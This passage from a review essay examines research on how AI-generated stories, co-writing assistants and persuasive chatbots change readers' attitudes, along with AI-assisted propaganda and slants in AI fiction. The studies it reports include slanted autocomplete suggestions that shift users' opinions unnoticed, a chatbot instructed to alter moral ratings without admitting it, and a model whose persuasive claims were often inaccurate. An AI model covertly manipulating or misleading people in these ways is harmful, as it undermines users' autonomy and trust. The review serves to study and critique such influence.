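3. The Storyteller combines the opening and the forecast effects into a plot.
4. The Autocompleter reads the profile, the plot and the participant's text so far, and suggests a few words whenever the participant pauses.

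Participants write the story themselves and press a key to accept a suggestion. They accepted about one in six suggestions. The Autocompleter has instructions not to describe what participants think or feel, because early testers objected when it finished the words "I was" with an emotion they didn't have. It also never states a policy argument, so participants have to draw their own conclusions from the events.

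The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer a new treatment had cured. A third used the same system as the first to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

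The second experiment, with 894 participants, used a vignette based on a NATO workshop scenario about the everyday consequences of a cyberattack on satellites.

Afterwards, participants rated how close the risk felt to them (psychological closeness), including how clearly they could imagine its effects on their own lives. They also answered questions about policy. The table shows the As-If Machine's advantage over each comparison group in standard deviations. "Unfamiliar" participants had rated their familiarity with the issue at 1 or 2 out of 7.

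| Outcome | Science funding: against vignette | Science funding: against unrelated writing | Satellites: against vignette | Satellites: against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Policy attitudes, unfamiliar participants | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Policy attitudes, other participants | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.47 | 0.53 |

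The effects on closeness were almost the same for both issues, which suggests that the system can make quite different risks feel personal. The effects on attitudes differed between the issues, and for satellites they were more than twice the 0.24 SD average that researchers have found for films and broadcasts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who used the As-If Machine rated the personal importance of satellite security at 83 on average, compared with 72 after the vignette and 69 after unrelated writing.

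### Why opinions on science funding barely moved

The researchers measured attitudes to science funding with only two questions. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. People who had imagined the long wait averaged 3.84 out of 5, and people who had written about something unrelated averaged 3.83. This isn't surprising, because imagining a future delay gives people little reason to change their view of the past ten years. The other question asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. The same two groups averaged 19.4% and 16.8%, but individual answers varied so widely that the difference could easily be chance.

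The As-If Machine's advantage of 0.16 SD over the vignette is not much stronger evidence, because the vignette had no visible effect of its own. People who had read about the girl were, if anything, slightly less supportive than those who had written about something unrelated.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think many people had already made up their minds about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better than their views on satellite security. Settled opinions would also explain why the system had more effect on people who knew little about an issue. However, the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and they asked different questions in the two experiments. The evidence that familiarity matters is stronger for closeness than for attitudes.

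The participants least familiar with the topic, who probably had few firm opinions to defend, seem to have changed the most. This fits better with the idea that vivid scenes create new attitudes than with the idea that stories mainly remove objections. But these participants also had the most to learn. About a third of the comments on what had worked in the satellite exercise were about how much participants relied on satellites, often to pay by card or phone.

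### Closeness mattered more than absorption

The researchers designed the system to produce transportation, but it doesn't seem to have worked mainly in that way. They combined the two experiments and estimated how the As-If Machine's advantage over the vignettes might have passed through closeness and transportation. Each route's contribution is the product of its steps:

- Through closeness alone: 0.37 × 0.42 ≈ 0.15 SD
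- Through closeness and then transportation: 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05 SD
- Through transportation alone: 0.01 × 0.21 ≈ 0.00 SD

Together, these routes account for 59% of the effect on attitudes, and closeness alone accounts for about three-quarters of that share. The calculation assumes that feeling close to the risk came first and made people more absorbed. If absorption came first, transportation would account for more of the effect. The two measures also overlap, because one transportation question was whether people could picture themselves in the scene, which is much like imagining the effects on their own lives.

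The estimates also have the usual problem of mediation analysis, because the researchers randomly assigned the writing task but not the feeling of closeness. In the science experiment, the effect through closeness was 0.33 SD compared with unrelated writing, but the total effect was only 0.10 SD. The rest of the effect must therefore have been negative:

0.33 − 0.23 = 0.10

Something about the exercise may have reduced support for science funding even as closeness increased it. A simpler possibility is that people who already valued science felt closer to the issue whatever they wrote about, in which case the estimate of 0.33 SD is too high.

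Neither experiment shows how much the personal fit contributed. People in the vignette group read a story that they had not written and that was not about them. People in the unrelated-writing group had a personalised task and wrote their own text, but on a different topic. Personal fit, the choice of scenario and co-writing could each explain the advantage over the vignettes, since writing a story may change attitudes by itself. To isolate personal fit, researchers could have people write about an event in a stranger's life with the same help. The experiments also measured attitudes to policy rather than moral judgements, and only immediately after the task, so they don't show whether the effects lasted.

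### How a close fit can backfire

The participants' comments show several ways personalising a story can go wrong. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the consequences of funding cuts, but others found it unbelievable, especially if they had written about a minor illness. A detail could also be plausible when the AI chose it but become implausible as the participant's story developed. In the satellite experiment, lack of realism was the most common complaint, at 37% of the substantive criticisms, but the average effect on attitudes was still large.

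Two participants received suggestions that contained false details about their lives, including a call to an aunt who had died. Readers accept invented details about a fictional character, but a story about the readers themselves has to get such facts right or leave them out.

Other people became so interested in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. About 13% of the criticisms in the science experiment were of this kind. In the satellite experiment, some people complained that their story did not explain how the attack had caused the disruption or how better security could have prevented it.

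### Health stories for older readers

Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, tested personalised stories that people only had to read. Thirty-one adults aged 61 to 82 described a health habit they wanted to change, what made it difficult and why it mattered. The AI model GPT-4o-mini chose a suitable way of coping and wrote a first-person story of about 350 words, in which someone with a similar difficulty makes modest progress. Its instructions prioritised shared difficulties and values over shared age or background.

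Each person read two personalised stories and two fixed ones about eating habits. The researchers did not tell them that an AI had written the stories or that some were personalised. On seven-point scales, people rated the personalised stories 0.58 points higher for relevance and 0.40 points higher for relatability. Personalisation did not reliably increase their ratings of empathy with the narrator, which already averaged about 6.3 for the fixed stories and so had little room to rise.

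Someone who wants to exercise more will find a story about exercise more relevant than one about diet, so some of the benefit may come just from choosing the right topic. Even within the right topic, the plot had to suit the reader. One person found checking a bicycle's tyre pressure "too small of a step" and preferred the story in which the narrator pumped up the tyres. The study shows that readers can notice a good fit, but it did not measure whether the stories changed anyone's attitudes or habits.

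### Personalised political conversations

The largest test of personalisation used conversations rather than complete stories. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

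The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained some models on conversations that included these details and nine other facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. In the third method, a separate model used the same information to choose from at least 12 candidate replies the one most likely to persuade the participant.

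Personalisation increased the effect of a conversation by 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved opinions by 8.5 points, so personalisation made them only about 5% more persuasive. None of the personalisation methods added more than one point. By comparison, the effects of two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because their developer had trained them differently.

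Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models different instructions about how to persuade. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and their supplement compares each strategy with it.

| Strategy | Difference from the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 |
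| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Tell stories and share personal experiences | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The storytelling conversations changed people's opinions, but by no more than the conversations with the basic instruction. The standard error was 0.23, so the true difference is probably between about −0.5 and 0.4 points. The estimates for storytelling ranged from −0.80 to +0.75 points in different parts of the research, and none was statistically significant. Moral reframing was slightly worse than no strategy, which is a reason to doubt that changing a story's moral vocabulary would help much.

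These results seem to contradict the doorstep experiment, in which stories persuaded people but arguments did not. One possible reason is that canvassers have real experiences to share. Another is that an AI can produce more relevant facts in a few minutes than a canvasser can. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. However, when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

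Whether prompting a model to use information makes it more persuasive also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same information prompt on newer models with 19,145 participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They conclude that the prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT much less persuasive. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised support for its side by 17 percentage points with a plain instruction and by 13 with the information prompt.

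### What remained after a month

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The table compares one of the two sets of conversations with a group that only read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model.

| Format | Effect immediately (points) | Effect after a month (points) | Share remaining |
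|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Written message | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

The conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but its advantage had almost disappeared a month later. An experiment that measures attitudes only immediately afterwards, as both As-If Machine experiments did, could therefore overstate the advantage of an interactive format.

### Fitting an argument and fitting a story

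Matching arguments to people helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose half of an audience moves 10 points after an argument about cost and 8 points after one about fairness, while the other half does the reverse. Giving everyone the same argument moves them 9 points on average, and matching raises this to 10. If both arguments move everyone 9 points, matching adds nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect they found as evidence that people respond to political messages in much the same way. The effect may also have been small because the models were poor at predicting which argument would suit each person.

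Personalising a story can add information as well as determine which message a person receives. A fact about housing costs is the same for everyone, but the consequences of a satellite failure depend on whether someone carries cash or pays by phone. A story about that person's day can include details that no general message would. The AI models in the political conversations had information about people's opinions and backgrounds but not their daily lives, so those experiments provide little evidence about this kind of personalisation.

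The contrast between the two projects is nonetheless smaller than it looks. In the political experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation, whereas the As-If Machine's 0.54 SD combines the effects of fit, scenario and co-writing. It is fairer to compare that 0.54 SD with the effect of a whole conversation without personalisation. If opinions in the political experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, that effect was about 0.34 SD, and personalisation added about 0.02 SD. The issues also differed. Most of the political conversations were about familiar controversies, and the As-If Machine had little effect on attitudes to science funding, the more familiar of its two issues.

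Hackenburg and colleagues varied personalisation and storytelling independently, so their data could show whether personal information helps more when the model tells stories, but they report the two effects only separately. A direct test would compare personalised and unpersonalised versions of the same AI-written story, and measure readers' moral judgements as well as their views on policies. A story about the reader's own life may work less well for moral judgements, because it mainly gives the reader a selfish reason to care. For example, readers might want better satellite security because their own bank card could stop working, without becoming more concerned about anyone else.

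## What changes when the reader takes part in the story

Readers of "Murder at the Mall" cannot save Katie. In an interactive version, they might send the sisters home early, play the doctor who signs the patient's day pass, write the next scene themselves, or ask Joan afterwards what she thinks of psychiatric hospitals. Games and "choose your own adventure" books have offered some of these options for decades, but their creators had to prepare every outcome in advance. A story with eight successive two-way choices needs 256 endings if its branches never merge. An AI can wait until the reader has acted and write only the ending that this reader reaches.

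### Four ways to take part

The best-known theory of interactive stories comes from Green and Jenkins (2014), in *Interactive Narratives*. They argue that these stories differ from traditional ones mainly in giving readers more control and having a looser plot. Control lets readers fit the story to their own interests, which may draw them in further. It may also make them feel responsible for what happens and let them try out being a different kind of person. Green and Jenkins expected these experiences to affect attitudes and behaviour, but left open whether interactive stories are more persuasive than traditional ones.

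The effect of taking part in a story may depend on how the reader does it. The simplest way is to choose between branches the author has written. Readers who decide that Joan should ignore a man behaving strangely may blame themselves for the stabbing, and remember it better as a result. But each decision interrupts the story, which could break their absorption. Readers may also pick the option that fits their existing views, although the author still controls what happens next.

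Playing a character should make identification easier, because players can choose actions they agree with. But a player who makes the doctor act exactly as they would themselves has not taken on anyone else's viewpoint. Feeling responsible for the outcome could also shift attitudes in either direction. After signing the pass and learning of Katie's death, one player may decide that day passes are dangerous, while another may defend the decision by insisting that nobody could have known.

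Co-writers produce their own details and reasons. People tend to find arguments more convincing when they thought of them themselves, which psychologists call self-persuasion. However, finding the right words may leave co-writers less attention for imagining the scene, and they are free to take the plot wherever they like. The As-If Machine limited this freedom by having the AI choose the event participants wrote about.

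Readers who talk with a character can raise an objection and get an answer, which might change their minds where a fixed story would not. Conversations with an AI about politics changed opinions more than a written message did, at least at first. But a reader who is objecting is counterarguing, which absorption in a story is supposed to prevent. A character who always agrees with the reader may also just confirm what the reader already thinks.

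### Interactive stories compared with fixed ones

To test whether making choices matters, researchers have to keep the story the same. *Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change* did this by "yoking" participants together. One group of 331 people made eight decisions while reading about a single parent of three who becomes homeless. The software saved each finished version and gave it to someone in the other group, which had 303 people and made no decisions. Both groups therefore read the same range of stories. Afterwards, participants could donate any share of a one-dollar bonus to a housing charity.

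Making the decisions increased people's sense of responsibility for the story by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. It did not significantly affect how much they identified with the parent or how meaningful they found the story. Both groups gave away about 30% of their bonus. After allowing for the other measures, the researchers estimated that making the decisions increased donations by one percentage point, with a standard error of three. The true effect could therefore be several points in either direction.

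The choices may have been too trivial to matter. Leaving a letter unopened until the next day gave the character three days to pack instead of four, and every version ended with a friend offering the family a home. Even the people who made the decisions did not feel very responsible.

Earlier studies with harsher games had more encouraging results. Steinemann and colleagues (2015) used *Darfur Is Dying*, a game in which a refugee has to avoid a militia, and most players lose. People who played the game or read an interactive text version donated more to refugees than people who read a fixed text or watched a video. The interactive text worked as well as the animated game, so graphics don't seem to explain the difference. But the study was small and did not match the events that participants saw across groups, so the interactive groups may have encountered different events as well as making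 choices.

Dillman, Rogers and Barnard (2015), in *Eliciting Behavior From Interactive Narratives*, also report a positive result from experiments with simple online stories. Control over a character's choices strengthened people's connection with the character, and people who felt more connected were more likely to do a charitable act that suited the character. Players had not practised the act in the story, so they weren't just repeating what they had made the character do. The result held for happy and unhappy endings. However, generous people may connect more easily with a generous character, which could explain the link between connection and charity.

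Identification can also be misleading. In the homelessness experiment, people who identified more with the parent donated less. About 23% of participants had been through something similar, which probably made it easier to identify with the parent and harder to spare the money. The negative relationship was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for this experience.

Simply adding choices to a story therefore seems to do little. Choices with serious consequences may do more, but the studies that suggest this had weaker designs.

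### Writing with a slanted assistant

The evidence for co-writing is stronger, although it comes from opinion pieces rather than stories. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people were asked to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they later gave in a survey. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

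Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with later models and more topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, and could press a key to accept them. On a five-point scale, their opinions were almost half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone.

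Another group saw a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without its help. The list had a smaller effect than the suggestions, so information alone doesn't explain the shift. But people may have skimmed the list, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they were thinking about what to write.

About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions too were closer to the AI's side than the control group's were. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group in other ways. But one would expect them to include many opponents of testing, which should have moved their average away from the AI's position.

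The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4, which has also since been replaced. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. People who used the assistant shifted towards the AI's position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

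Few participants noticed the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers expected a warning about the bias to reduce the shift in people's views, but it didn't, whether people received it before they wrote or straight afterwards.

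Warnings also failed in Marsh and Fazio's study of errors in fiction, where readers did better only when they flagged the errors as they read. Williams-Ceci suspects that writers may likewise need a reminder next to each slanted suggestion, but the team has not tested this. The team also measured opinions only in the short term, so these experiments don't show whether the shift lasts.

### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own idea

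*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens while people write with a slanted assistant. The team interviewed 19 people who had just used one to write about social media. They played back each session on screen and asked what the writer had been thinking at particular moments. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded with GPT-3.

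They describe a process with three stages. First, a suggestion appears when the writer pauses to think, and the writer starts reading it instead. The writer then asks whether they agree with the suggestion, which is easier than working out what they think themselves. If they accept it, they change the wording or add an example from their own life, but usually keep the main idea.

One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted the AI's critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the AI's positive tone and argued against its points, so it still influenced what that essay was about. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, though they could not control which ideas the AI offered them.

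The recorded sessions fit this account. People accepted about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone, presumably because they spent time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, multiplied the odds that the essay would mention it by 3.97. If 20% of essays would have mentioned loneliness anyway, this would raise the share to about 50%:

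0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

0.25 × 3.97 ≈ 0.99

0.99 ÷ (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.50

For text people wrote entirely themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise a topic's probability from 20% to about 29%.

These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. The assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so someone who began writing about loneliness was more likely to see suggestions about it. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with a critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and bullying, and people with a positive one wrote more about global connections.

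Bhat and colleagues think writers' opinions change along with their essays through self-persuasion, because writers add their own experiences to the AI's ideas. They acknowledge that their study doesn't establish this. Williams-Ceci mentions other possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have one side's arguments fresh in their minds.

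The findings also complicate the idea that interruptions make a story less persuasive. Interruptions may make a reader less absorbed, but one that replaces a writer's own idea with the AI's is part of how the AI influences the text. In a story, the AI could suggest events rather than arguments. If the writer pauses after the patient leaves the hospital, the AI could suggest that the patient looks agitated, or that he stops to buy his mother flowers. The writer could build on either sentence, and neither states an opinion about day passes. It is unclear whether such suggestions would change the writer's attitudes as much as slanted arguments do.

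### A chatbot that argues about right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured moral judgements directly. They recruited 53 people with an average age of about 23 at the University of Hong Kong and gave them eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each act was on a scale from 1 to 9.

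After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it replied in text. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without admitting it. It was instructed to make judgements rated above 5 more lenient, for example by mentioning the pressure the person in the scenario was under, and those rated below 5 stricter, for example by mentioning harm that the person should have foreseen. When the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, the control condition, participants chatted about neutral topics such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

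Participants rated each scenario again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time about two weeks later. The table gives the average ratings of those 47. The first row includes only 26 of them, because the others had not given any low ratings for the chatbot to raise.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
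| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, by about 1.3 points towards strictness and 0.5 towards leniency. Two weeks later, they still differed significantly from the first ratings. The abstract says the effect grew stronger over that time, because the standardised effect sizes were larger at the end. But the ratings themselves did not change significantly between the second and third measurements in either direction, so the data don't show an absolute sleeper effect.

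### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The results are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings away from the nearer end of the scale. People's answers vary somewhat from one occasion to the next. Suppose a student usually thinks the manager's act deserves a 6 but happens to give it an 8. The chatbot will argue for leniency, but two weeks later she will probably answer closer to 6 whatever it said. This effect, called regression to the mean, lowers high ratings and raises low ones, which are the same changes the chatbot argued for.

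The control scenarios don't rule this out, because their average began near the middle of the scale. They included both high and low ratings, which could drift in opposite directions without changing the average. An overall score that Teng and colleagues used to compare the two conditions has the same problem. It counted any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for the scenarios that people discussed, but for the control scenarios it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so low ratings drifting up and high ratings drifting down would cancel out.

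The researchers address this objection in their supplement by separating control scenarios with high first ratings from those with low ones. Straight after the chats, ratings had changed significantly more for the discussed scenarios than for control scenarios that started on the same side of the midpoint (*p* = .045 for leniency and .008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect, but participants probably remembered the rating they had given five minutes earlier, which would have kept the control ratings steady. Talking about an act might also change people's judgement of it even if the chatbot took no side, and comparing these conversations with chats about pets can't rule that out.

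The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, ratings of control scenarios that had started high had also fallen significantly (*p* = .005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings of the scenarios people had discussed with the lenient chatbot did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion had lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed because the control ratings fell. To show that some of the effect remained, the researchers would have to compare the full change from first to last rating with the change in these matched control scenarios, and they do not report that comparison. It would have been simpler to choose the chatbot's direction at random for every scenario.

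The data also do not fully support the title's claim about "moral values." A participant who hears that the manager may have been under pressure could judge him less harshly without caring less about fairness. The effect did not reliably extend to a second question about how much punishment the person deserved, although the chatbot's instructions did not mention punishment.

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues believe the participants were unaware of the influence. This evidence is indirect, because a person can find a chatbot pleasant and still notice that it keeps making excuses for the teacher.

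The chatbot was also a discussion partner, with no character or plot. A character in a story might be more persuasive, because the reader cares about them, or less persuasive, because the reader expects a villain to defend immoral acts. So the experiment shows that an AI can probably shift moral judgements in a short conversation, but it gives little evidence about what fiction would add.

### Long role-play with AI characters

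People who use companion services such as Replika and Character.AI may talk to the same character for months. Unlike the television characters that viewers form parasocial relationships with, an AI character replies, and many users tell it very personal things. Such a character has far more time to influence someone than a chatbot does in a five-minute conversation, and more information about what matters to them.

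Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then had 110 of them talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, users saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week they began to see the two more similarly. People who already have a companion may therefore come to see a new character in a similar way after only a few conversations. The result may not apply to people who have never had a companion, since all the participants were existing users.

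The questionnaires covered users' sense of connection, how much they disclosed, how attached they were and whether they felt bad without the companion, but not their moral attitudes. Hwang and colleagues write that much of the earlier research on psychological effects looked at immediate emotional responses, such as loneliness. This work can help explain why a user might trust a character, but it does not show whether months of adventures with a character who treats revenge as honourable would change the user's view of revenge in real life.

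Either result is plausible. Users who are attached to the character may make excuses for it, as viewers do for heroes they like, and they supply many of the story's reasons and events themselves. But they also choose the character and can steer it, so someone who enjoys stories of revenge may have approved of revenge from the start. A survey that found more approval among heavy users could not show whether the stories had changed their attitudes or they had held those attitudes already.

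## How AI stories could influence values across a population

How much AI stories influence a society depends first on how many people read or watch them. AI companies don't publish most of their data on this, but one public collection of conversations shows what people asked two free chatbots to write between April 2023 and May 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, ran the chatbots and published the conversations with users' consent.

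In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used an AI model to sort the 573,453 English-language conversations. About 34% involved fiction, including role-play, erotica and fan fiction (new stories about existing characters). The model's labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300 conversations.

Only 2% of the fiction users had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted one conversation per user, the share involving fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. Even the lower figure may not hold for AI users in general. The chatbots were on a website for machine-learning developers and didn't require an account, so they may have attracted technically skilled people, people in countries without access to ChatGPT, and people looking for explicit content.

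More recent figures cover particular products. Gupta and colleagues report that Character.AI, a role-play service, had more than 20 million monthly users, over half of them born since the late 1990s. Google's Gemini Storybook writes illustrated ten-page books for children and adults, but there are few figures on how many children hear AI stories. *StoryScope* reports that a detector flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, though, and the number of titles is weak evidence of how many people read them.

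The largest known audience for AI-made stories is in China, where at least 600 million people watch AI short dramas, serials made mainly for phones, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). Producers released about 550,000 micro and short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, and more than 94% were AI-made. One hit, about modern soldiers who land in the Song dynasty, has had over 4 billion views across 1,000 episodes, or about 4 million per episode. A team of six people made it, so "AI-made" doesn't mean that an AI chose the plot or its moral.

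AI stories could affect their audiences' values in three ways. An operator, such as a government or a company, could plant a message in them. A model could give its stories a slant that nobody asked for. Readers could also request stories that confirm what they already believe.

### Planted messages

Stories with a chosen moral are now very cheap to produce. *TF1-EN-3M* (Nadăș, Dioșan and Piscoran, 2025) describes three million fables generated with small, freely available models. Each fable fills six slots: a character, a trait, a setting, a conflict, a resolution and a moral. The researchers made the fables to train other models and did not test them on readers. But a propagandist could use the same method, fixing the moral and varying everything else.

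Evidence about persuasion comes from news-style articles. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early model, write articles making the same claims as six propaganda articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. Among 8,221 American adults, 24.4% agreed with a claim if they had read nothing about it, 43.5% after reading an AI article and 47.4% after reading the original propaganda. If agreement follows a normal curve, the AI articles raised it by about 0.5 SD.

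Stories with a planted moral would probably have a much smaller effect than these articles. The articles' claims were mostly about matters on which few people have firm views, such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. The articles generally stated the claim outright, and participants rated it immediately after reading. A novel that favours obedience over freedom has to change a judgement that readers have held for years.

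DC Weekly, a propaganda website with links to Russia, posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 it stopped copying other sites' articles and began rewriting them with GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, while its articles remained as persuasive as before. Other changes at the site could have contributed to the increase. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) also found leaked prompts in articles that it traces most probably to models from the Llama 3 family.

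DC Weekly also helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying yachts. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. This is a documented case of AI helping to spread made-up stories, but the site presented them as news, whereas readers of a novel know it is invented.

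Finding an audience is often harder than producing the text. OpenAI describes an elaborate Russia-linked campaign that seems to have reached relatively few people. It also reports that the most popular video on another operation's TikTok channel had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87. In a 2026 report, OpenAI found that even within a single batch of AI-generated posts, some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The company has an interest in showing that it stopped these campaigns early, but the view counts support its account.

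An operator that already has an audience doesn't face this problem. China's state-owned broadcasters are making more AI dramas, although Yicai Global's *China's State-Owned Broadcasters Turn to AI Dramas* gives competition from short videos as the reason. The Chinese state also influences stories openly, by restricting them. In December 2026, its broadcasting regulator began a campaign against micro-dramas that promote excessive wealth, violence or "outdated feudal ideas" (Xinhua, 2026, *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content*). Platforms must show fewer plots about domineering bosses and revenge, and their algorithms must not favour them (Lu and Jiang, 2026, *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing*). Landymore's *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas* (2026) reports that the regulator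 had already removed about 195,000 dramas as vulgar and 280,000 as formulaic.

One worry is that many similar stories could have a "cumulative indoctrination effect" over a long period. Downes (2026) quotes this phrase from The Guardian with approval in *China clamps down on flood of ‘vulgar’ and ‘homogeneous’ AI microdramas*. None of these reports includes evidence that the dramas changed viewers' values, or that removing them will.

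### Slants that nobody asked for

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Most of the 11,800 stories had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving traditions and organising a community event. In one story for Ghana, young people have forgotten the old ways because of smartphones and the lure of the city, until the protagonist holds a festival. Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the stories, which played down real conflicts, put stability above change and tradition above growth.

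That is a moral outlook, and people who read hundreds of stories expressing it might come to share it. However, Elkins points out that the study used one model and one prompt. Asking for a story that represents a country may also invite more folklore and festivals than asking for a thriller would.

Other models repeat themselves too. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent requests such as "Write a story" to four models from different developers. Of the 20,000 resulting stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". The researchers could inspect the training data of one model, OLMo 3. In its post-training data, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour after its initial training, only 3.8% of the stories contained any of these words. A moral slant could arise in the same way, from a small part of the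 data and without anyone intending it.

*StoryScope* gives better evidence about moral content. Its researchers worked out the premises of 10,272 human stories and had five models each write a story from every premise. One of those models, Gemini 3 Flash, then recorded features of all the stories, including its own. In a small check, its answers agreed well with people's.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
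|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Plot resolves in inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

These features could influence readers in different directions. Plots that depend on the protagonist's choices may strengthen the belief that people control their own lives, as the film about the circus star did. Endings in which characters accept their situation may encourage readers to put up with injustice. Explaining the themes may make the moral clearer but less persuasive, since *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites research suggesting that values can be more persuasive when a story implies them than when someone states them.

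Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked for the stage of training at which AI fiction becomes bland. They gave the openings of human stories to four versions of OLMo 32B, saved at successive stages, and compared the continuations with the originals. For stories from *The New Yorker*, a classifier labelled about 20% of the original sentences as expressing conflict. In the continuations, this share fell from 47% before post-training to 7.5% in the finished model. The share of emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the originals.

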